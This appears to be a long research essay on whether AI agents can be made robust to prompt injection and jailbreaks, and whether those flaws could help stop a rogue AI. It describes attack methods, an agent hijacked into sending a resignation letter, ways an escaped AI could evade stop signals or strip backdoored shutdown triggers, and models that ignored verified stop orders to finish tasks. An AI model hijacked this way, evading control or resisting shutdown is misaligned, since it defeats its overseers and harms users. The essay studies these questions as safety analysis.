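P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. P₋ and P₊ are its probabilities under the bad and the good source, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α tiny, but a prompt can raise it again. If the prompt consists of sentences that the bad source is much more likely to write, the model acts as though it were continuing the bad source's text. Each such sentence typically multiplies the odds of the bad source by at least e^β, where β measures how much the two sources differ. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of the following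 length, in sentences, makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad source:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here ε is the remaining gap between the model's behaviour and the bad source's, on a scale from −1 to +1.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of α, making bad behaviour much rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt an attacker needs. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. Suppose β is 5 and ε is 0.1. If log(1/α) is 18, the bad source has a weight of about one in 66 million, and the attacker needs five sentences. If log(1/α) is 30, the weight is about 160,000 times smaller, at one in 10 trillion, and the attacker needs seven.

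An experiment tested this on a chat model, Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so the experimenters trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as the prompt. The chat model's good behaviour broke down after about three sentences, and a standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training, so that training may have made each hostile sentence more effective.

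The theorem has strong assumptions. The bad source must stay bad whatever the prompt contains, and each new sentence must keep distinguishing it from the good one. Real models may not divide neatly into two such sources. If training removed a behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply, but nobody knows how to confirm such a removal. Wolf and colleagues also assume that the attacker can write a prompt as long as necessary, whereas someone who hides text in a web page controls only part of what an agent reads. The theorem also covers only the text a model writes, and the software around an agent can block a harmful action even if the model requests it.

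An older result suggests that robustness can conflict with accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that sorts items into two classes, +1 and −1. Each item comes with one strong clue, which equals the right class 95% of the time, and many weak clues, say 10,000. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in the direction of the right class. A single weak clue is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a program that relies on that average is right about 99.9% of the time.

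Now suppose an attacker can change every clue by up to 0.06. This barely affects the strong clue, but it moves the average of the weak ones from 0.03 to −0.03, so the program is wrong about 99.9% of the time. A program that used only the strong clue would be right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No program can be very accurate both with and without an attack. A program that is right 99% of the time without one can be wrong on at most a fifth of the 5% of items whose strong clue is wrong. So when the clues disagree, it must follow the weak ones at least four times in five. The attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% of items, where the strong clue is right, and the program will get at most a fifth of those right. Its accuracy under attack therefore can't exceed 19%.

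The conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data that Tsipras and colleagues invented, and they acknowledge that in other cases a program might be both accurate and robust. But when they trained image classifiers on plenty of real pictures, training against attacks still lowered ordinary accuracy. An agent could face a similar conflict when a malicious instruction looks just like a genuine installation step, though it can also compare the instruction with the user's request, which someone writing a web page can't alter. OpenAI, at least, reported no loss of ordinary ability when it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

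### Image classifiers, Go programs and broken defences

The experimental evidence is more worrying than the theorems. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a barely visible change to a picture could make an image classifier misidentify it. The same change could also fool a different network trained on different pictures. Over the following years, researchers proposed many defences, and others regularly broke them with variations on known attacks. Training on altered pictures helped but didn't solve the problem, and researchers were still trying to explain it in papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

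In 2023 researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The opponent was so weak that amateurs could beat it, but it exploited KataGo's poor evaluation of stones arranged in a ring. Go programs ought to be easier to protect than image classifiers or language models, because their opponents can make only legal moves and the programs play far better than any human.

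Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new opponents against each. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues retrained that opponent with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. Next, they ran nine rounds of training in which the program and its opponent took turns to improve. The last opponent still won 90% of games, though it was trained with only 26% of the computing power used to train the program. Finally, they built a strong program with a different type of neural network, which lost 78% of its games against another version of the attack.

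Human novices can easily learn to defend against ring attacks, but the programs mostly learned to resist the versions they had practised against, even after seeing a great many examples.

Defences for language models have had similar trouble. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Their attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences were meant to make the user's instructions stand out from the untrusted text. A standard set of attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but attacks designed to adapt to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time.

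Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone and allowed the attacker plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could fail, and didn't measure how much an attack would cost. Their results are good evidence against trusting any of those defences completely, but don't show what an ordinary criminal could do to a product with several layers of protection.

### When an attack costs too much

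None of these experiments proves that some attacks on language models will always succeed. Attack success rates have fallen sharply since Nasr and colleagues published their work in October 2025, partly because of automated attackers such as GPT-Red. Tseng and colleagues were also fairly hopeful about Go. They found that defending against any one attack took little computing power, and they used most of the computing power in their nine rounds to find new attacks. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely.

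Extra thinking time helped the Go programs too. One opponent won 81% of its games when the program made 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when it made 4,096. The closest equivalent for a language model is longer reasoning. In the 2025 attack contest, however, neither longer reasoning nor greater ability reliably helped, so it would be unwise to expect scale alone to fix the problem.

Even an imperfect defence can defeat most attackers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to extract secrets from an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 by sending it emails. None of their 6,000 attempts succeeded. Stronger attackers had often hijacked the same model in tests, so the challenge is better evidence about typical attackers than about the model's limits. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could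 do irreversible damage.

An attack also has to be worth the trouble. Suppose a criminal spends F dollars finding an attack and N agents read it. If it works on a share p of them, and each success brings in V dollars, the attack makes money only when:

N × p × V > F

If an attack costs $10,000 to find, works 0.2% of the time and earns $50 per victim, it has to reach more than 100,000 agents to make a profit. If better training cuts the success rate to 0.002%, the attack has to reach more than 10 million. Finding the attack would probably cost more as well. Most thieves would look for an easier target long before the success rate reached zero.

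Commercial pressure could stop well short of making agents fully robust, even if full robustness is mathematically possible. Once losses are small enough for customers to tolerate, companies have less reason to pay for further improvements. A government trying to reach one important target may attack even when there is no profit in it. An attacker can also pay once to search for a weakness, then try it on every agent that uses the same model.

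### What the UK's cyber agency and OpenAI expect

In December 2025, OpenAI and an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) both predicted that prompt injection would probably never go away. The official, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it makes people expect a similar cure. David C wrote that "prompt injection attacks may never be totally mitigated" because a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

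David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, recommends limiting what a model can do after it has been exposed to untrusted text. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more access than the company would give that stranger. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may need to do the job without a language model.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to test the agent built into Atlas, its web browser. In one demonstrated attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version to resist such attacks. It wants people to trust the agent as they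 would a competent, security-aware colleague, which is a lower standard than perfection.

These are expert forecasts, not proofs, and both came before the large improvements of 2026. The NCSC still advises caution. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance it wrote with agencies abroad, warns that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of language models, including prompt injection. In August 2026 the NCSC advised organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will replace this provisional advice.

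### Protecting an agent whose model can be fooled

David C cites a system called CaMeL as one of the first major attempts to deal with prompt injection through an agent's design. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose you ask an agent to send today's schedule to your boss, John Doe, an example from Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. A system like CaMeL would handle it as follows:

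1. A planning model reads your request but not your calendar. It writes a short program that fetches today's entries, has another model format them and emails the result to John.
2. Conventional software runs the program and fetches the entries.
3. The formatting model reads the entries and returns a tidy schedule. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
4. The software labels each piece of data with its source and keeps track of the labels as the program uses the data. It therefore knows that the schedule contains text from your calendar, where a stranger may have planted something.
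5. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. A rule might, for instance, forbid sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted document.

If a calendar entry contains an order to email your files to a criminal, your files won't be sent even if the formatting model obeys, because the program has no step that sends them anywhere. This is the closest thing agents have to the blank in a parameterised query. But the attacker can change what the email tells John, because the plan allows calendar text in the message.

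CaMeL's protection against leaks is less complete. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out that CaMeL's designers haven't proved that the labels catch every leak, and describe two ways in which private information could escape. They built an alternative whose tracking rules have a computer-checked proof.

The stricter checks also prevent a lot of useful work. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its rules on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of the 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as without the rules. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result on a wider set of tasks. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but let a few attacks through. Both teams were promoting their own designs and may not have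 got the best out of CaMeL.

Many tasks fail because they require the agent to act on untrusted text. If you ask it to pay a bill, the amount and the account number have to come from the bill. Garby and colleagues built a system that lets the planning model approve such data in advance. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its rules, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced its contents. Tracking where data came from can't solve this, because the user has told the agent to trust the file.

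Planning a task without seeing the material is also difficult. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, explains that developers have to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes its program before it sees any output. This takes a modest amount of work and only has to be done once. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL for such agents used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and manipulated images could still get past its strongest additional checks.

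Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, where designers can ensure that untrusted text never triggers a harmful action. A bank could accept those limits for an assistant that only answers questions about accounts. A rogue AI could use the same protection, since CaMeL's code is public, but the limits would hinder it more because recruiting people and trading with strangers would constantly require it to act on what they wrote.

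## Does robustness training remove a way to stop a rogue AI?

A hidden instruction that hijacks a customer's agent might also halt a rogue one. When a company trains its models to resist such instructions, it protects its customers, but it may also remove a way to stop an escaped AI. This worry is partly justified, because an escaped copy would keep its training and resist most of the simple tricks that work on weaker models. But its developer could search for more effective ones, and until an AI escapes, it is mostly criminals who benefit from the same flaws.

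### The argument

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave of the research non-profit FAR.AI, predicted that even very advanced AI systems would probably remain open to adversarial attack, and that this would undermine many plans for making AI safe. A reader commented that the weakness had a good side, because people could use it as a weapon against AIs. Spelled out in steps, the argument is:

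1. If an AI went rogue, people could use carefully chosen inputs to make it fail, reveal what it had done or halt.
2. Companies train their models to resist such inputs, because criminals use them against customers.
3. A model that has learned to resist criminals will also resist people who are trying to stop it.
4. So this training removes a means of defence against rogue AI.

The commenter's main example was an AI that had broken into a server and might have to keep talking to people. Testers could try to trick it into admitting a secret that they could then check. Armies might also design camouflage that confuses several vision systems at once, though the commenter doubted that this would defeat an army of robots.

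### Can outsiders halt an agent?

Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested the most direct use, halting an agent that is already doing harm. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, they gave web-browsing agents harmful tasks and put text meant to stop them on a page they would read. The two most effective kinds of text halted ordinary text-only agents in about 60% of the runs where the agent hadn't already refused the task. When the agents were instructed to ignore such signals, the two kinds worked only 8% and 16% of the time.

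One agent ran on a model with its safety training removed. A legal warning almost never stopped it, but the two most effective texts did in 36% to 39% of runs. An input can therefore stop an uncooperative agent when a polite request or an appeal to the law would not.

The same texts also stopped honest agents. GPT-5.2 completed 79% of a set of harmless tasks when the pages contained no signal. It completed 22% with one of the two best signals and less than 1% with the other. A website's owner could accept blocking honest agents on a few sensitive pages, but anyone who spread such text across the Internet would shut down many customers' agents along with the rogue one.

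Lee and colleagues also made sure that every agent saw the signal, because they wanted to measure only whether the agents would comply. In practice, someone would first have to get the signal to the AI. A hidden AI that deals with strangers can't avoid their messages, but people may not know which accounts it uses. The AI could also have one expendable copy read the messages before the others do.

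The number of copies is another problem. If 1,000 copies read a signal that halts each of them 99% of the time, about ten will keep running, and any one of those could restart the rest if it can reach the weights and the hardware. Halting a copy ends one conversation but doesn't delete anything. Such a signal could give people time to find the servers, but they would probably still need to switch them off.

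### Training a model whom to obey

Companies train models to rank instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's ranking puts the system message, which the company writes, at the top. Below it come the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user, and finally the output of tools, which includes web pages and emails. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the rule as a process of narrowing down the possible replies. The model goes through the sources from the top, and for each one:

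allowed replies = (replies allowed so far) ∩ (replies this source asks for)

If no reply can satisfy both sources, the model ignores the lower-priority one. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model will still answer in French when a user asks, because it can do that without revealing the PIN, but it won't give the PIN to a user who asks for it.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini to follow this ranking as follows:

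1. A language model writes an instruction from a trusted source, leaves a blank for a less trusted message, and writes a short program that can check whether a reply obeys the instruction.
2. An attacking model fills the blank with a message that conflicts with the instruction. It tries the message on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revises it a few times.
3. GPT-5 Mini answers, and the training software rewards it if the checking program finds that it obeyed the trusted source.

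Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model loses its reward if it refuses them. Without these requests, it could score well by refusing anything that mentions a password.

Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model also followed higher-priority instructions more faithfully. When the system message contained safety rules, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. However, the model did not improve at handling conflicts between the system message and the developer. Such training is imperfect in other models too. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give too much weight to a user's request even when a system message should overrule it.

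Under this kind of training, resisting strangers and obeying the developer are nearly the same skill. As long as the developer controls the software that labels each message, a more robust agent is also easier for them to control, so the third premise is false.

After an escape, it is mostly true that robustness training removes a way to stop the AI. Whoever runs the escaped copy's harness, which may be the AI itself or its human allies, now writes its system messages. The developer can reach the copy only through an email or a web page, which the model has learned to trust least. Claiming to be the developer won't help much either, because the copy couldn't tell a genuine order to stop from a fake one, and Guo and colleagues found that their training also made the model better at resisting fake system messages.

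### When an agent can check who is asking

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested whether models that resist strangers also resist their operators. They took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, inserted a stop request partway through and observed what seven models did next. In the 63,000 main tests, the model could ask the harness to check a digital signature, a code that only the real operator could have produced. In a smaller set, the request was plain text and the model had no way to check it. They also hid stop requests in files that the agent read during its work, and obeying these would be a mistake.

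The table gives the results for one set of tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands.

| Model | Didn't stop, no way to check | Didn't stop, signature check available | Stopped for a planted request, no way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
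| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |

When models couldn't check a request to stop, most either obeyed too many planted requests or ignored too many ordinary ones. Fable 5 stopped for only one planted request but failed to stop for 23% of the ordinary ones, while Gemini stopped for almost anyone. With the signature check, Fable 5's failures fell to zero. So a model can resist strangers' attempts to stop it and still stop for its operator, provided it can tell them apart. DeepSeek was an exception, doing fairly well on both counts without the check and no better with it.

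GPT-5.6 Sol's result is also surprising because OpenAI had trained the model on attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker, yet it stopped for 12 of the 32 planted requests. Perhaps a request to stop looks harmless compared with a request to steal something, so training a model to resist requests to steal doesn't make it ignore requests to stop. If so, commercial training needn't remove this response, although the results for Fable 5 and Qwen suggest that some training does. Thirty-two requests per model is a small sample, and 20 of them were in code files.

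A model can use a signature to verify who sent a stop order, but the signature doesn't make it obey. When Biyani and colleagues replayed real developers' sessions, the models failed to stop only 1.4% of the time, but 61% of those failures came after the harness had confirmed the signature. Some models put finishing the task ahead of stopping. In another test, Kimi K3 was told to stop because of its token budget. It treated the order as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

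These models were trying to finish work that a user had given them, and none was known to have aims of its own. Biyani and colleagues warn that a model with such aims might resist more. It might also persuade its operator never to send the request, in which case it would score as perfectly obedient on the test. Companies have a reason to build the signature check because it prevents mistaken identity, which is also a problem for their customers. But the check would not stop a rogue AI, which would ignore the request even though it knew who had sent it.

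### Could a rogue AI remove the flaws itself?

The commenter thought these flaws would be most useful once AIs had started retraining themselves without permission. The essay's author replied that an AI able to do that would probably make itself robust as well. If so, there might be only a short period when an AI is dangerous enough that people need to exploit its flaws but is still vulnerable to them, though the flaws could give people an early warning.

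How long an escaped AI stays vulnerable depends on how much computing power it has. Finding new attacks to train against takes a lot, as the work on Go programs and GPT-Red showed, and an AI hiding on a few rented machines might not have enough. But if its developer had already done that training, the copied weights would include the resulting robustness. The best version of the commenter's argument is that commercial training could give an escaped copy a protection it would struggle to build for itself.

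But the developer still has the original weights. It can privately test millions of inputs on the same model without alerting the escaped copy, and use the weights to calculate which ones are likely to work. Most criminals can do none of this with a closed model, so training good enough to stop them may leave flaws that the developer can still find.

That advantage fades if the copy keeps retraining, because an input that works on the original may no longer work on the copy. But attacks often transfer between quite different models, so a few small updates probably wouldn't protect the copy.

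### Why the flaws are still worth fixing

While people look for a way to stop one rogue AI, others can use the same flaws against the agents that people rely on. Criminals already do this, and a rogue AI could too. Customers' agents would be attractive targets because they come with computing power, passwords and permission to spend money. An AI that could hijack them wouldn't need to rent as many servers. Gleave also worries that AI systems with good aims won't be able to restrain hostile ones that can exploit them.

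His larger concern is the helper systems that people use to train or check the main system, which is the one that acts in the world. A common kind of helper scores the main system's answers, and training rewards the main system for high scores. If certain answers fool the scorer, training will push the main system towards them even if nobody intended it to cheat. Gleave rates this risk as high for methods that train on a scorer's feedback and lower for tools that only inspect a finished model, since the main system gets no reward for fooling them.

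One commenter questioned whether scorers need to be robust, arguing that people can keep checking the main system's answers and correcting the scorer, so a fragile scorer only means collecting more human feedback. Gleave argued that the extra feedback might be enormous, and that by the time people noticed the cheating, training might teach the model to hide it better. They disagree mostly about whether people can supply corrections as fast as the model finds new tricks.

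Ideally, then, overseers would be robust and the systems they watch would be easy to break. Companies will find that hard to arrange if they build both from the same model.

In 2023 the essay gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transformed the world, 45% that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Attacks on agents have become much harder since then, so the 20% estimate may now be too low. The commenter had argued for keeping the flaws but still guessed that solving robustness would do more good than harm. That seems right as long as most AIs do honest work, because criminals can exploit the flaws every day, while people would only rarely need them against a rogue AI.

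### Planting a shutdown trigger

As a compromise, the commenter also suggested making AIs robust in general but leaving a few secret weak spots. Alan Chen's essay *Backdoors might be good for AI safety* develops a similar idea. A backdoor is a deliberately planted response that a model gives only when its input contains a certain trigger. Chen suggests training a model to answer a rare piece of text with a command that ends its own program. The developer would keep the trigger secret from the model, and Chen believes the model couldn't find the backdoor even by examining its own weights.

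Chen admits that the plan has serious limits. By the time anyone needs the trigger, the AI may have copied itself to many machines, and people would have to reach every copy. If it has split its weights across machines, the command would shut down only part of it. Retraining could remove the backdoor. Developers would also have to choose a trigger so rare that it never came up in ordinary use. Finally, the command works only if the software around the model runs it, and an escaped AI could write software that doesn't.

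Cryptography offers some support for the idea that a model couldn't find its own backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. In one hypothetical example, a bank pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The company secretly builds the program so that a tiny change to an application, such as in the last digits of the amount, gets any loan approved.

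One way to do this is with a digital signature. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature, and changes the answer if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, and seeing old ones doesn't help anyone make a new one. The other way is to tamper with the random numbers used in training, without changing the training method or data.

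| Type of backdoor | Where it works | Who can't find it | Does it survive more training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | People who can only try inputs | Yes |
| Tampered random numbers | Two simple kinds of model | Even people with the weights and training data | Unknown |

The guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. An escaped AI could read its own weights and retrain them, so a shutdown trigger would have to be undetectable in the weights and survive retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues proved each property for a different type of backdoor, and their strongest guarantee covers models far simpler than an LLM.

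Chen's own method, which plants the trigger through training examples, has another weakness. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a trigger rule taught only through labelled examples can't be as hard to reconstruct as a cryptographic secret. If training on 1,000 examples teaches a model to recognise the triggers, anyone with 1,000 such examples can repeat the training and get a program that recognises them too. In experiments consistent with the proof, models with 7 to 9 billion weights could learn only rules that were also easy to recover.

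An escaped AI would still need those examples, and it might not have any if the developer had kept the trigger secret and never used it. But Kaneko considers only whether somebody can reconstruct the rule. An AI could retrain its weights without knowing the trigger and hope that the backdoor disappears.

A planted trigger looks most useful against an AI that is still on its owner's servers but has interfered with the normal controls. The trigger would also create a risk for customers, because anyone who learned it could halt every agent built on that model. A company would have to accept that risk for a safeguard that no customer had asked for.

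### A climb to Armageddon

A broader argument would count against many safety measures, including robustness training. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If you give it to her, she may die instead of breaking a few bones. They argue that AI could be in a similar position:

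1. A serious safety failure will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it comes.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, we shouldn't take the measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to locks on doors or clean surgical instruments, because those don't make burglars or scalpels more powerful.

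Robustness training fits the pattern better than most safety measures. Businesses restrict what agents can reach partly because strangers can hijack the agents. If training removes that worry, businesses may give agents more money and machinery to control, and a later failure could do much more damage.

The weakest premise is that failure is certain. Let p be the chance of a serious failure and H the harm it would do, with subscript 0 for a world without the safety measure and 1 for a world with it. Counting only this harm, the measure is worth taking when:

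p₁ × H₁ < p₀ × H₀

The climber is certain to fall whatever you do, so only the height of the fall matters. But a measure that cut the chance of failure from 100% to 20% would be worth taking unless it made the failure more than five times as bad.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety can't improve fast enough. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, chance variation would eventually put danger ahead for a while. These are good reasons to doubt that the chance of failure will ever be zero, but it doesn't have to be zero unless the possible harm has no upper limit. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the harm may have no limit, since an AI could do worse than kill everybody.

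They concede more to measures that also limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Such measures could be worth having even though people would respond by giving agents riskier work. One example is software that limits what an agent can do after it reads a stranger's text, which makes attacks both less likely to succeed and less harmful when they do. Robustness training on its own mainly makes them less likely to succeed.

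The argument also depends on the flaw holding agents back. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think other definitions would work. A hijacked shopping agent does far less harm than that. Leaving agents easy to hijack would help only if the small losses from hijacking persuaded companies to keep them weak, but so far companies have responded by training better models and selling more agents.

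## Will robots give AI agents physical reach?

Karnofsky's argument ends with military power, which depends on physical work that software can't do alone, such as guarding a door or repairing a turbine. Robots could do that work. Companies have strong reasons to build them, and the models that control them improved quickly in 2026. But robots still fail at many household jobs, few of them do paid work, and there are far too few to run the mines, chip plants and power stations that AI depends on. For now, an AI that needed physical work done would usually do better to hire a person.

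### How a model moves an arm

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA. This is a language model that takes in pictures as well as text and produces movements instead of sentences. Google set the pattern in 2023 with a model called RT-2. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift:

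1. The software sends the model the instruction and a picture from the robot's camera.
2. The model answers with a string of numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217".
3. The robot's software treats 128, 91 and 241 as a position for the gripper, the next three numbers as its angle, and 217 as how far to open or close it. The arm moves a few inches.
4. The camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times before the can arrives.

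Google's robot data showed the model how to move a can but contained nothing about Taylor Swift. The model had learned what she looks like from the Internet.

Collecting the robot data was slow. Google's workers spent 17 months steering 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 small jobs, such as opening drawers. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but nobody had been keeping records of motor commands.

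Robots can also learn in simulation, where they can fall thousands of times without being damaged. Simulation works better for walking than for handling cloth or liquids, which simulators imitate less well. Finally, a robot can practise on the job, with software that rewards successful attempts.

### From π0 to π0.7

Physical Intelligence, a start-up that five roboticists left Google to help found, has used all of these sources except perhaps simulation. It introduced its first general model, π0, in October 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). The company followed it in April 2025 with π0.5, which could tidy homes it had never seen, and in November with π\*0.6, which learned from its own practice. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled how much work π\*0.6 got through and roughly halved its failures.

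In February 2026 Physical Intelligence described how π0.6 performed for two businesses. A laundry robot ran without help 92% of the time, and a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At 92% autonomy, the laundry robot still needs human help for about 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

The next model, π0.7, came out in April 2026. It combines a language model with 4 billion weights and a network with 860 million that generates the movements, as The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains. If you ask it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, one model chooses the next small step, such as opening the basket, and another draws a picture of how the scene should look afterwards. π0.7 uses both, along with recent camera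 images and a note about how fast and how well to work, to produce the next movements.

That note also lets a model learn from clumsy attempts, which would normally teach it to be clumsy. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes labelling each attempt with its speed and quality, so that the model can learn from poor attempts and still aim for good ones when it controls a robot. The company could therefore use failed runs, video of people and data from many kinds of robot.

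When told only to load the sweet potato, π0.7 made some false starts and completed part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company found only two closely related episodes in its own data, and both involved little more than moving the basket, so the model must have combined skills from other tasks.

π0.7 also folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from a much smaller robot. It succeeded about as often as expert human operators who were steering those arms through the task for the first time. They had an average of 375 hours' experience of remote control. This is impressive, but folding a shirt through an unfamiliar machine is much harder than folding it by hand, so the model was competing with people at a disadvantage.

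The clearest results for robots in unfamiliar homes come from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials in 30 homes it hadn't seen. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. That success rate would be unacceptable for a human cleaner, but robots have rarely done this well in strangers' homes.

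### General-purpose models at the controls

Ordinary chatbot models can now control robots too, without any special training. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra looked at the camera images and chose where each gripper should go, and simple software worked out how to bend the joints. Astra completed 22.48% of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, completed 0.88% with the same software.

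The table compares Astra's success rates with those of DM0.5, the best specialised model.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences of actions | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra often chose the right action but carried it out badly. In one task, it turned a spare camera to get a better view of a rack of tubes, but failed to insert them. It also knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block.

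*Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that two months later, in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Astra on the simulated version of the benchmark. The Chinese technology site DoNews (2026) gives the score as 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. RoboDojo reports both a success rate and a score with credit for partial progress, and these accounts don't make clear which one Anthropic used. Even if the 64.9% includes partial credit, it is a large improvement over a model released shortly before. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations", and according to DoNews, the company also said that the model beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots.

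Astra's successor did best in a different test. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had models control a simulated humanoid after five practice attempts at each task, carrying forward only the notes and code they had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

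Performance on real hardware is worse than the best simulated results. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that the original Astra reliably picked things up and put them down, but succeeded in only 40% of real-world trials overall. It failed every trial of some tasks that required exact alignment.

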